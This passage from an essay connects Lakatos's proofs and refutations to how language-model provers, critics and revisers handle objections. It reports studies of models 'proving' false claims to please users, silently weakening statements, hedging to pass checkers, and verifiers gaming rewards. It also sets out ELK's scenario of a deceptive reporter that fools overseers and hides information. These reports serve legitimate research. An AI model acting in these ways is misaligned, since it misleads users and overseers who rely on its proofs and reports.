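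Feferman also objects to the method itself, asking where the first proof comes from, since Lakatos begins with one that already has clear steps. Currie offers a partial answer from Lakatos's other writings. In the ancient method of analysis and synthesis, one derives consequences from the conjecture until one reaches something known to be true, then tries to reason back to the conjecture. The extra assumptions needed to reason back become the first lemmas.

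Feferman also asks what makes one proof better than another. He answers that mathematicians can recognize an adequate proof, one with no gaps or unsure assumptions, and that logic can explain what makes it adequate. This gives someone revising a proof a good reason to stop, which Lakatos doesn't clearly provide. But it doesn't explain why the theorem about simple polyhedra is better than the one about convex polyhedra. Both can have adequate proofs, but the theorem about simple polyhedra covers more polyhedra.

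The history of Cauchy's theorem is also in dispute, partly because Lakatos changed his mind and argued in a later essay that Cauchy had made no mistake. On this reading, Cauchy's x could take values infinitely close to π, and the theorem required the series to converge there too. Fourier's series does not converge at those values, for much the same reason that it needs ever more terms near π, so it is not a counterexample. Currie points out that, if so, Seidel reinterpreted Cauchy's proof within a different theory of numbers rather than correcting it.

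Feferman rejects the later reading. Abraham Robinson's modern theory of infinitely small numbers can make the theorem true as stated, but it relies on logical ideas that Cauchy's contemporaries didn't have. Robinson, interpreting Cauchy slightly differently, found that the theorem still needed an extra assumption such as uniform convergence. Cauchy defined infinitely small quantities as variables that approach zero, though he used them inconsistently.

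If Lakatos's later reading is correct, his best historical example of a hidden lemma did not contain one. With today's definitions, the proof still needs uniform convergence, whatever Cauchy meant. Currie thinks Lakatos should have relied more on the merits of his rules and less on their agreement with history.

### Examples in online mathematics

Online discussions provide evidence that doesn't depend on reconstructing history. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, studied a blog on which 27 people solved an International Mathematical Olympiad problem in 74 minutes. Of the 174 comments, 33% mainly concerned examples or counterexamples, 20% conjectures, 14% proof strategies and 10% concepts. Most of the rest were social remarks and clarifications. On MathOverflow, a question site for research mathematicians, 34% of the sampled responses gave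 explicit examples, and people corrected errors in 37% of the discussions.

So examples play a large part in informal mathematics, as Lakatos thought, but the figures provide less support for the rest of his method. The blog count combines supporting examples with counterexamples, and the participants knew that the statement they had to prove was true. On MathOverflow, Martin and Pease saw little of the concept-building that Lakatos described, because most questions were about extending or refining existing knowledge.

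The Olympiad problem was about a "windmill", a line that turns around one point until it hits another, then turns around that one. Some participants took the line to extend in only one direction from the point, so they found counterexamples to the result they had to prove. An equilateral triangle with a point at its centre exposed the misunderstanding. Martin and Pease suggest that the word "windmill" caused it, since the sails of a windmill extend from the hub in one direction. They add that Lakatos gives advice on finding hidden assumptions but doesn't explain where they come from. If names are one source, an AI reasoner could look for hidden lemmas by replacing each suggestive name with its definition and rereading the proof.

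They also found that Lakatos's categories depend on context. In one MathOverflow discussion, somebody asked why a number *q* had to be odd, and the answer's author agreed that it didn't. This could count as clarifying the example or as removing an unnecessary condition. An AI reasoner doesn't need to settle which label is right, as long as it notices that the argument works without the condition.

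### The procedure for an AI reasoner

Alpha eventually complains that the class will go on forever, meeting stranger and stranger counterexamples with longer and clumsier theorems. Lakatos notes that the definition of an ordinary polyhedron filled 45 lines of the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Gamma replies that the counterexamples may run out one day, though nobody will know when they have. A reasoner with a limited budget needs a more practical rule, so the procedure below includes one:

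1. List the lemmas, including the claim that together they imply the conclusion. Search for cases that break any of them.
2. If a case breaks only a lemma, replace that lemma with one that survives and that the proof can still use. Leave the theorem alone.
3. If a case breaks a lemma and the conclusion, make the lemma a condition, worded as the proof needs it.
4. If a case breaks only the conclusion, take it through the proof one operation at a time until something goes wrong. For the cylinder, this happens when there are no diagonals to draw. State the assumption that failed there, admit that it was missing, and return to step 3.
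5. Go through the whole proof again with the new condition. Remove conditions that no step uses, and reject any that merely restates the conclusion.
6. Look for cases that satisfy the conclusion but that the theorem now excludes. If they matter, look for a deeper proof or a more general formula.
7. Stop when every lemma is either a stated condition or has a proof from results the reader accepts, and a fresh search aimed at each lemma has found nothing. If no step of the proof explains why a new condition is needed, stop there too, and present the claim as a conjecture.

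How far to repair the proof also depends on what the theorem is for. Someone who only wants to count the edges of solids with flat faces and straight edges can stop before dealing with the cylinder. The theorem should then state both conditions, so that a later reader who has a cylinder can see that the theorem doesn't apply to it.

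## How language models revise arguments after an objection

Many AI systems that write mathematics in ordinary language run a version of this procedure. One call to a language model writes a proof, another criticizes it, and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the critic accepts the proof or the budget runs out. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits a 2025 pipeline of this kind with solving five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, using general models that did much worse without the pipeline.

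How well the reviser repairs the proof depends on what the critic checks and what training has rewarded.

### How the loop works

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to score proofs before it trained its proof-writer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The researchers then trained the verifier to predict these scores. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score *s* and the verifier gave it *s′*, the verifier's reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

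This reward had a loophole, because a verifier that gave a bad proof the right low score received full reward even if the faults it listed did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Once its judgment counted towards the reward, the average quality of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate. The meta-verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so some of the rise may only reflect the verifier learning to write criticism that the meta-verifier rates highly.

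The proof-writer had a different weakness. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found faults. The researchers made the proof's score worth 76% of the reward and an accurate self-assessment worth the other 24%. If the self-assessment is otherwise well argued, the rewards are:

| Verifier's view of the proof | Proof-writer's own view | Reward |
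|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

Admitting a failure therefore scores higher than hiding it. But a flawed proof also scores 1.00 if the verifier misses the flaw and the proof-writer calls the proof correct.

For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 critiques of each. It picks the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight critiques (preferably ones that report a fault), and writes a revision for every pair. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 critiques, or for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

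Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on the Gemini model. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) explains that the verifier releases a correct solution, sends one with small faults to the reviser, and sends a critically flawed one back to the generator, which starts again. Aletheia can also give up on a problem. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct.

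In February 2026, two versions of Aletheia attempted FirstProof, a set of ten research questions. Feng, Jung and colleagues report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) that both versions offered solutions to the same six questions and none to the other four. Most of the experts consulted accepted the better solution to each of the six, although they disagreed about one.

A final automated check had marked one of the rejected proofs "fixable" and rewritten it, but experts still found a critical flaw. The proof was meant to show that the Euler characteristic, which extends V − E + F to other shapes and to higher dimensions, is even whenever a symmetry swaps the points of a space in pairs and leaves none in place. For example, sending every point on the surface of a cube to the opposite point pairs up the 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V, E and F are all even and so is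 V − E + F. For more general spaces, the argument needs some finiteness condition. The proof didn't supply one, and the revision left this hidden lemma in place.

Choosing between repairing a proof and starting over is a separate problem. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to abandon a plan at the first difficult step and try another, so they never work on any plan for long enough. Like Gamma, they surrender early, but they do so repeatedly. In the paper's system, also called QED, a separate model diagnoses each failed proof. If the plan is sound, the prover must try it again. If the plan has gaps, the system revises it. The system starts from scratch only if the whole approach seems wrong.

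Experts gave QED 18 research projects whose solutions they didn't know, and it completed five, for roughly $50 to $1,000 each. On two of these, a simpler loop without a fixed plan kept changing strategy and never produced a complete proof.

### One objection, two revisions

Suppose a model claims that, for positive whole numbers, if *m* divides *n*², then *m* divides *n*. Its proof has three steps:

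1. Every prime factor of *m* divides *n*².
2. A prime that divides *n*² also divides *n*.
3. So every prime factor of *m* divides *n*, and therefore *m* divides *n*.

The critic answers with *m* = 4 and *n* = 2. Since 2² = 4, 4 divides *n*², but it doesn't divide 2. Here are two possible revisions:

| | Bad revision | Good revision |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | "The claim fails for perfect squares such as 4." | "Step 3 fails. The only prime factor of 4 is 2, which divides *n*, but 4 contains it twice." |
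| New claim | If *m* is not a perfect square and divides *n*², then *m* divides *n*. | If no prime divides *m* more than once and *m* divides *n*², then *m* divides *n*. |
| Proof | Unchanged | Steps 1 and 2 are unchanged. In step 3, *m* is now a product of different primes that all divide *n*, so *m* divides *n*. |
| Another case: *m* = 8, *n* = 4 | Refutes the new claim, since 8 divides 16 but not 4 | Falls outside the new claim, since 2 divides 8 more than once |

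Both revisions handle the critic's counterexample, so a critic that only retests 4 will accept either, even though the bad revision still contains the original faulty step.

The good revision also excludes only values of *m* for which the original claim fails. If a prime *p* divides *m* more than once, then *m* = *p*²*k* for some *k*. Let *n* = *pk*. Then *n*² = *p*²*k*² = *mk*, which *m* divides. But *n* is smaller than *m*, so *m* can't divide *n*, and the original claim fails.

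### Characteristic faults

The same example shows how revisions usually go wrong, and each fault has a counterpart in Lakatos's classroom.

| Fault | What it looks like in the example | Counterpart in Lakatos |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false premise | A user asks for a proof of the original claim, and the model writes one | Delta's certainty that the theorem is already proved |
| Accepting a false objection | The critic offers *m* = 12, *n* = 6 against the good revision, which already excludes 12, and the reviser retreats to prime values of *m* | Needless surrender or withdrawal |
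| Breaking another step | The reviser writes "prime power" for "prime" throughout, which makes step 3 valid and step 2 false | Alpha's lemma that every face has a diagonal, which excluded the tetrahedron |
| Changing a definition silently | "*m* divides *n*" comes to mean that every prime factor of *m* divides *n*, so 4 now "divides" 2 | Monster-adjustment, or monster-barring if the new meaning excludes the case |
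| Hedging | "*m* divides *n* for all suitable *m*" | Exception-barring that ends in Alpha's Perfect Definition |
| Satisfying the critic | The reviser excludes perfect squares because the critic mentioned 4 | Piecemeal exclusion |

Warning a model about such faults doesn't seem to be enough. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on the 200 proof problems in their RFMDataset and sorted the failures into ten types. The models made unjustified or false intermediate steps, invented facts and left proofs incomplete. Some solved fewer than 20% of the problems. Prompts that told the models to reflect on particular kinds of failure did not fix the reasoning. The models were from the generation of OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, so the success rates are out of date.

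The strongest evidence concerns false premises. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) used a model to turn 2025 competition problems into plausible false statements, which an expert then checked. One original problem asks for all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the only solution is the zero function. The altered version asks for a proof that a non-zero function also works. On the 501 altered problems, GPT-5 "proved" the false statement 28.5% of the time, the lowest rate of the eleven models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.1% of the time.

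The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a model goes along with a user's mistaken belief. It is more common on harder problems. GPT-5's rate on the proof problems was 21% when it could solve the original problem and 47% when it couldn't. Users are therefore more likely to get a false proof on problems where the model is also less able to notice the error.

The best models have improved a great deal since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) asks models to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. GPT-6 Astra claimed no proof in its 168 responses to the August 2026 problems. It called the statement false in 77 and admitted in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it. Other current models do worse. A model that always admitted it couldn't prove the claim would score 66.7% on this test, but in October Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. None of the open-weight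 models beat 66.7% either.

Both tests use false claims, so they don't test whether a model will give up a correct proof when somebody raises a bad objection. That risk is real. Nature reports that language models used as checkers still miss many errors and also report errors that aren't there. The original DeepSeek verifier could earn full reward when it reported such nonexistent errors.

The available studies mostly count faulty proofs, not faulty repairs, so it is harder to establish how often a repair breaks a different step. A related and better documented problem is that agents get stuck supporting an unneeded step. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* reports that these agents often add a condition to get past a difficulty and then try to prove that condition.

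The paper gives an example from work on a conjecture by the mathematician Jean-François Le Gall about random triangular networks drawn on a sphere. An agent system called Danus produced a theorem that relied on two extra assumptions, one about how the network's points spread over the sphere and one about distances at different scales. Danus had turned the missing lemmas into explicit assumptions, as Lakatos recommends, but the conjecture remained open. The paper's own system later proved the conjecture without those assumptions, although the two systems ran under different conditions.

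Models silently change the meaning of a statement often enough that two groups of researchers have built checks for it. An and colleagues found that models sometimes alter a quantifier, add an assumption, or prove a special case and present it as the original theorem. QED's verifier therefore compares the problem, word by word, with what the proof establishes. Dekoninck and colleagues give a response one point out of three if the model repairs the statement without saying so, and two if it acknowledges the change. They note that models sometimes add an assumption or reinterpret a concept and call this "standard", as Delta did when defending his definitions of a polyhedron.

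Comparing the words doesn't reveal a change in meaning if the words stay the same. On another FirstProof question, one version of Aletheia interpreted the term "slice filtration" in an outdated sense. Reviewers classified its answer as a misinterpretation and didn't check the rest of the proof.

A model can satisfy any critic that only looks for false statements by hedging. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can get programs past a checker by writing a very weak specification (the statement of what the program should do). For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

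Vague wording in a proof has much the same effect. An and colleagues found that models write "clearly" at the hardest step and explain the easy ones at length. QED therefore requires the prover to mark the difficult original steps and write them out in full. When the researchers removed this rule on a problem that needed both a lower and an upper bound, the prover worked out the easier lower bound and only sketched the upper one.

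The incentive to satisfy the critic is easiest to see in an artificial task. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to replace every digit of a number according to a table, but the verifier checks only the end of the answer. An answer that is right only at the end gets the same reward as one that is right throughout, so the model has no incentive to get the other digits right. Similarly, a critic that tests only *m* = 4 would accept the bad revision about perfect squares.

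### Copies of one model as critics

Lakatos's pupils are useful critics partly because they want different things. Delta wants to save the theorem, for example, while Kappa doubts everything. A user can tell copies of a language model to play these parts, but the copies all have the same training and may overlook the same errors.

Suppose a critic overlooks the fault in half of all faulty proofs. If it does so at random, the chance that eight separate readings all miss a given fault is (½)⁸, or 1 in 256. If instead half of all faulty proofs contain only faults that no copy of the critic can detect, eight readings will miss the faults in half of the faulty proofs, just as one reading does.

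*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, accepting a proof only if the critic accepts it in all eight readings. The rule protects against random lapses, but it also rejects more valid proofs. A critic with a random 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof in each reading would reject about 34% of valid proofs over eight readings.

There is some evidence that the errors are shared. An and colleagues at first used one model, in separate calls, to write proofs and to check them, and it often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. Petrov and colleagues had a model choose the best of four of its own responses to a false statement, and it often preferred a false proof to an honest answer. For the larger of the two models they tried, this selection lowered the rate of false proofs by only 8.4 percentage points, much less than choosing an honest answer whenever one was available would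 have.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically. The objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't count agreement between the models as independent confirmation. This seems right, because agreement is weak evidence if the models tend to miss the same errors, whereas a counterexample is equally good whichever model finds it.

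QED's results show that a model can sometimes check its own work well. In the runs where GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, it accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts agreed each time. The checker was given only the problem and the finished proof, and it followed a strict list of checks. But with only 17 acceptances, a checker that is wrong about one acceptance in ten would still have about a one-in-six chance of getting them all right. Several of the 17 proofs were probably for the same project, and the figure doesn't show how many correct proofs the checker rejected.

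A system can get the variety that HRL's students had by using critics from different companies, as QED can, or by giving each critic different tools and reading material.

### Written arguments and the reasoning behind them

A model's written proof may not be the reasoning that led to its answer. Shao and colleagues point out that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty logic or lucky mistakes. It can then write a tidy argument for that answer.

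Petrov and colleagues found signs of this in the small model Qwen3-4B. Asked to prove the false statements in *BrokenMath*, the model went along with 55.5% of them. When the researchers then asked it to prove the opposite of each statement, it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. The side it argued for therefore depended heavily on the request.

Whether the written steps led the model to its conclusion matters for revision, though not for checking whether a proof is valid. If the model reached its conclusion because a user had asked for it, refuting a step removes that step from the text but doesn't change why the model reached the conclusion. The next draft may well reach the same conclusion by another bad step.

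Feng, Trinh and colleagues found that when Gemini evaluated a finished solution separately from its earlier thinking, it detected flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage a model to guess or bluff, or that a long train of thought may make a wrong solution look better supported than it is. In either case, the critic should be given the argument without the thinking behind it.

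Luong and Mirrokni recommend asking a model to prove or refute a claim in a single request, which they call balanced prompting. A user can also give the two tasks to separate copies of the model. If both produce confident arguments, at least one contains an error, and the user knows to look for it before relying on either.

### What improves revision

Separate criticism helps even a weak model. When Qwen3-4B repeatedly checked and revised its answers, its rate of false proofs in *BrokenMath* fell from 55.5% to 43.1%. With an added warning to both the solver and the checker that the model might be too ready to agree, the rate fell to 32.1%. Extra training on good responses lowered the rate only to 50.9%.

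Concrete counterexamples give a model firmer grounds for revision. In *CRAFT*, a workflow for claims about machine learning and optimization, a language model first judges whether a claim is true, false or uncertain and explains why. A program then searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the model uses it to correct its judgment and repair the claim, and the program tests the repaired claim in the same way. If a thorough search finds no counterexample, the model can reconsider any objection it raised, which gives some protection against mistaken objections.

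On 50 claims, this feedback raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 78% to 94%. None of the seven models tested became less accurate, though some may not have improved. The benchmark's 25 "canonical" repairs all passed the second search, but they appear to be reference answers. If so, the result is little evidence of how well models write their own repairs. The method also depends on the quality of the search and works only for claims that a program can test.

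Other tools help only with the errors they can detect. Feng, Trinh and colleagues found that web search greatly reduced references to papers that don't exist, but Aletheia then made a subtler mistake, citing real papers for results they don't contain. Access to Python made little difference, perhaps because the model already calculated well. Proof assistants can check every step, but only if someone has translated the argument into a formal language.

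Some newer systems also keep a record of earlier criticism. *Turing Agent* describes one, Ansatz, that stores facts, plans and counterexamples and reuses them on later problems. For the claim about *m* and *n*², the record would contain the pairs (4, 2) and (8, 4), and a program could quickly test each new version against both. The version that excludes perfect squares would fail on the second pair. The version that excludes values of *m* with repeated prime factors would pass, but its proof would still need checking, because passing two tests doesn't prove the claim for every *m*.

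## Revising analogies and arguments outside mathematics

Euler's conjecture about polyhedra began as an analogy. A polygon has as many vertices as edges, so V − E = 0, and Euler looked for a similar relation for solids. Pease, Guhe and Smaill's *Some Aspects of Analogical Reasoning in Mathematical Creativity* quotes his 1750 letter to Christian Goldbach, in which he wrote that there must be general theorems about solids, just as there are about plane figures.

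An analogy gives a reason to look for a theorem, and sometimes a first guess at it. It has no lemmas, so if the guess fails, whoever is revising the analogy has to examine the comparison itself.

### From polygons to four dimensions

The most direct way to extend V = E from polygons to solids is to raise every dimension by one. Vertices become edges and edges become faces, which gives the conjecture E = F. Cangiotti and Nappo (2022) point out in *Reasoning by Analogy in Mathematical Practice* that the cube is a counterexample, since it has 12 edges and 6 faces.

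Pólya found a better comparison by listing the parts in order of dimension and counting the figure itself as one part. Polygons then satisfy V − E + 1 = 1, and polyhedra satisfy V − E + F − 1 = 1. In both equations the signs alternate and the total is 1. According to Pease and colleagues, Pólya used this analogy to judge Euler's conjecture after it had been proposed. The polygon equation is true and the polyhedron equation has the same form, so the conjecture deserves a serious attempt at a proof.

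Pólya's version also gives the right answer in four dimensions. The tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of the cube, has 16 vertices, 32 edges, 24 square faces and 8 cubes, and 16 − 32 + 24 − 8 = 0. Adding 1 for the tesseract itself gives 1, as Pólya's pattern requires. Without the figure itself, the total for a convex body in *d* dimensions is 1 − (−1)ᵈ, which is 0 when *d* is even and 2 when *d* is odd. Somebody who remembers only that the answer for solids is 2 might wrongly expect 2 in every dimension.

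This is easy to prove for cubes of any dimension. Along each coordinate, a point of the cube is at one end, at the other end or in between. Each part of the cube corresponds to one such choice per coordinate, and its dimension is the number of coordinates that are in between. Each end therefore contributes a factor of +1 and each in-between a factor of −1, so the total for a d-dimensional cube, including the cube itself, is (1 + 1 − 1)ᵈ = 1. Other convex bodies need a longer argument, and a machine-checked proof now covers every dimension.

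The comparison with polygons also obscures a condition on the shape of a solid's surface. V = E holds even for a square with a square hole in it, which has 8 vertices and 8 edges, so studying plane figures would not reveal that a hole through a solid can make Euler's formula fail. In the plane, every separate piece of a boundary is a loop, but the surface of a solid can be shaped like an inner tube, as the picture-frame's is, instead of a sphere. Euler's formula holds for convex solids because their surfaces are always deformed spheres.

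### Finding the property that carried the argument

When an analogy fails, the reviser should ask which property of the familiar case made the argument work there, and whether the new case has it. Euler, for example, treated an infinite series as if it were a polynomial to find the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ….

A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is the product of the factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r. The function sin(x)/x also equals 1 at 0 (taking its limit there), and its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler therefore wrote

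sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)⋯

The coefficient of x² is −1/6 on the left and −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) on the right, so the sum is π²/6.

This is correct, but the rule behind it is false for functions in general. Multiplying sin(x)/x by eˣ gives a different function with the same roots and the same value at 0. This counterexample is local, because it refutes the rule but not Euler's answer. The rule works for polynomials because the only polynomials without roots, real or complex, are constants, whereas eˣ has no roots and isn't constant. About a century later, Weierstrass's factorization theorem repaired the rule by allowing an extra factor without roots. For sin(x)/x that factor is 1, which is why Euler got the right answer.

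Cangiotti and Nappo ask when an analogy gives real support to a conjecture. They adapt three conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse: the similarity must matter independently of the argument, it must be relevant to the conclusion, and there must be no known essential difference between the cases.

One of their examples starts from the fact that, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with a given total edge length, the cube should have the largest volume. This is true, and for the same reason. Replacing two unequal sides of a rectangle by their average keeps the perimeter and increases the area, as when 3 × 5 becomes 4 × 4. The same step works on any two unequal edges of a box.

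But one can also write the area xy as 3x²⁻² + x²⁻¹y²⁻¹ − 3 sin²⁻²(y), since the first and last terms cancel. Changing each 2 in the exponents to 3 and bringing in z gives 3x + x²y²z² − 3 sin z. The two formulas have the same form only because somebody rewrote the first one for this purpose, and the second has nothing to do with volume. An AI reasoner that offers an analogy should therefore name the shared property and explain its role in the original argument.

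Sometimes no new case can keep all the properties of the old one. Pease and colleagues give the example of William Rowan Hamilton, who wanted to build numbers from three parts that would behave like complex numbers, which have two. He couldn't define a suitable multiplication for three parts. He succeeded with four, but only after he gave up the rule that *ab* = *ba*. He kept most of the analogy and was open about what he had dropped.

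### Concept-stretching

When Alpha accuses Delta of shrinking the concept of a polyhedron, Delta answers, "I do not contract concepts. It is you who expand them." Delta has a point, because many of the class's counterexamples depend on concept-stretching, which means applying a term to cases its first users did not have in mind. Another pupil, Pi, later argues that the picture-frame doesn't contradict Euler's conjecture if "polyhedron" keeps its original, unspoken meaning, and does so only once people agree to call it a polyhedron.

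The quarrel over whether the star-pentagon, the face of the urchin, is a polygon shows how people use analogies to defend stretching a concept. Delta compares the star with ordinary flat shapes and asks for its area. Gamma compares it with a closed chain of rods. Lakatos's footnotes add two analogies from real mathematicians.

Louis Poinsot argued in 1809 that algebra doesn't separate star polygons from ordinary ones. For example, the side *s* of a regular pentagon in a circle of radius 1 satisfies s⁴ − 5s² + 5 = 0. Its two positive solutions are about 1.18, the side of the pentagon, and about 1.90, the edge of the star-pentagon. Schröder argued in 1862 that algebra had gained a great deal by extending powers from whole numbers to fractions, so geometry might gain from polygons with a fractional number of sides. The star-pentagon would have 5/2 sides, because its five edges go round the centre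 twice.

Even Delta's demand for an area can be met by joining any chosen point to the ends of each edge and adding up the areas of the triangles, counting those that run backwards as negative. The total is the same whichever point is chosen, but it counts the middle of the star twice. Opponents could fairly say this is no longer what they mean by area.

The right analogy depends on the purpose. Euler's formula concerns only how vertices, edges and faces fit together, so Gamma's chain of rods is the relevant comparison. The star has five vertices and five edges, so V = E still holds after the stretch, although Euler's formula fails for the urchin. Someone who wants to paint the star needs its ordinary area and should side with Delta. In such a dispute, an AI reasoner should state which properties its argument relies on and give the result under each meaning of the term, without having to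 decide what a polygon really is.

### From mathematics to other AI problems

Several researchers have tried to build these ideas into programs. Pease, Guhe and Smaill describe work with a system that compares formulas from two domains, finds a more general formula that covers both, and pairs the matching terms. It can also rewrite one domain to reveal a match, as Pólya did with Euler's formula. In *Using analogical representations for mathematical concept formation*, Pease, Colton and colleagues (2010) argue that programs that invent concepts could use visual representations as well. For instance, a program that draws numbers as patterns of dots might identify which numbers form squares.

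*Applying lakatos-style reasoning to AI problems*, by Pease, Ireland and colleagues (2010), extends Lakatos's methods to planning, to problems with many constraints, and to specifications of what a system must do. In each area, they look for work that corresponds to each of Lakatos's methods and suggest extensions. Suppose a specification requires a lift never to open its doors between floors. A rescue from a stuck lift is a counterexample. The designers could add "except during a rescue", but they would do better to ask why the rule exists. If its purpose is to stop people falling into the shaft, the revised rule should allow the doors to open only when something prevents a fall.

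### Rebutting and undercutting

Suppose a vase looks red, and someone concludes that it is red. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to object. A rebutting objection gives a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a catalogue that lists the vase as white. An undercutting objection challenges only the support for the conclusion. If a red light is shining on the vase, its appearance is no longer good evidence of its color, but the vase may still be red.

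Pease and Aberdein (2011), in *Five Theories of Reasoning*, match global counterexamples to rebutting objections and local ones to undercutting objections. The match is a little loose. In Pollock's example of an undercutting objection, a red light shining on a vase leaves the premise true, since the vase does look red, whereas a local counterexample shows that a lemma is false. More exactly, a local counterexample rebuts a lemma and so undercuts the argument that relies on it.

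An AI reasoner should still respond differently to undercutting and rebutting objections. After an undercutting objection, it should look for new support and, until it finds some, treat the conclusion as unsupported rather than false. After a rebutting objection, it has to weigh the conclusion itself against the new evidence.

Lakatos's principle that a false conclusion always points to a false lemma works for proofs, but not for many everyday arguments. Pease and Aberdein illustrate this with the story of Reg Prentice, a British education minister who asked for more money for nursery schools. Joel Barnett, who controlled spending, told him, "Your arguments are unanswerable. And the answer's no." A mathematician couldn't accept a proof and still reject its conclusion, but each of Prentice's arguments could have been sound and the money could still have done more good elsewhere. When a conclusion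 fails outside mathematics, a reasoner should look for a missing consideration as well as a false premise.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin included exceptions in his model of ordinary argument. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, and people born there are generally British, so Harry is presumably British, unless his parents were foreign nationals. "Presumably" indicates how strong the conclusion is, and "unless" introduces what could defeat it.

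Pease and Aberdein point out that "unless" is ambiguous. The medieval logician Walter Burley took "every man besides Socrates runs" to mean also that Socrates does not run. If "unless" works the same way, the argument that Harry is British unless his parents were aliens implies that he isn't British if they were. But he might have been naturalized, so the exception only removes the reason for thinking him British. Similarly, "all polyhedra except those with tunnels satisfy Euler's formula" shouldn't be taken to mean that no polyhedron with a tunnel satisfies it. A pyramid with a square tunnel through it does, because it has 13 vertices, 20 edges and 9 faces, and 13 − 20 + 9 = 2.

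### The builder and the breaker

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center revised a real informal argument in this way. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes their method as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train an AI system and a breaker describes a situation in which the proposal would fail. The builder can then challenge the details of that situation or make a new proposal.

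Their example is an imagined AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage would also look good if a plan removed the diamond and fed the camera a false picture. The researchers therefore want to train an additional part, the reporter, to describe what the system has worked out about the diamond.

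The first proposal is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the right answers, and hope that it will also be honest in harder cases. The breaker replies with a reporter that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. This reporter gives the right answer in every training case, but it calls the diamond safe whenever the footage would fool a person.

The builder revises the training so that a person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool an observer, and supplies the correct answers. If this operator exploits a software flaw that the observer doesn't think of, a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, and training corrects it.

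The breaker then describes a more thorough reporter. If people could think of a hundred software flaws, this reporter checks for all of them, so it does as well as an honest reporter in the new training. But it still uses only human concepts, so if the AI later exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows, the reporter will say that the diamond is safe.

Both counterexamples refute the same hidden lemma, that only an honest reporter could do this well in training. The revision defeated the first counterexample without making the lemma true, because the training answers still depended on what people could understand. The researchers next considered using AI assistants to teach the operator more science, but training might find useful knowledge more efficiently than science could. They also considered having people adopt the best predictive model available, but that model might contain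 nothing that corresponds to a diamond. After these failures, they stopped relying on better training answers alone and looked for ways to favour an honest reporter over a dishonest one that does equally well in training.

The center later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexamples that defeat them. Proposals in one group rewarded reporters whose answers vary, since an honest reporter would distinguish a safe diamond from a faked picture of one. A dishonest reporter could earn the same reward by answering at random. Other proposals therefore rewarded answers that helped a second AI. The reporter could then hide useful information in its choice of words, so some proposals restricted the wording and required consistent answers. It might still hide information in claims that nobody can check,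 such as claims about the far side of the moon. The judges thought this last counterexample needed a further pessimistic assumption, and they gave prizes to proposals that no other counterexample defeated.

### Where a single counterexample is not enough

The breaker needs only one failure because the builder claims that the method works in every plausible case, whereas most claims outside mathematics are not meant to hold that widely.

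One late bus does not refute the claim that buses on a route generally run every ten minutes. An AI reasoner should keep such a claim, describe the exceptions it knows about, and check whether the present case is one of them. A late bus last Tuesday hardly matters to a traveller, but the absence of buses on public holidays does if today is a holiday. The reasoner should also say what would make it give up the claim. If it counts every missing bus as an exception, the word "generally" protects the claim from all counterexamples, as Alpha's Perfect Definition does.

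A single case cannot refute a claim about probability. Suppose a clinic claims that a treatment works for 90% of patients. If this is true and patients' results are independent, a random group of ten will include at least one failure about 65% of the time. Four or more failures would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so they would be good evidence against the claim. This calculation doesn't apply if a critic searched thousands of records for four failures. Before counting cases as evidence, the reasoner should ask how the critic found them.

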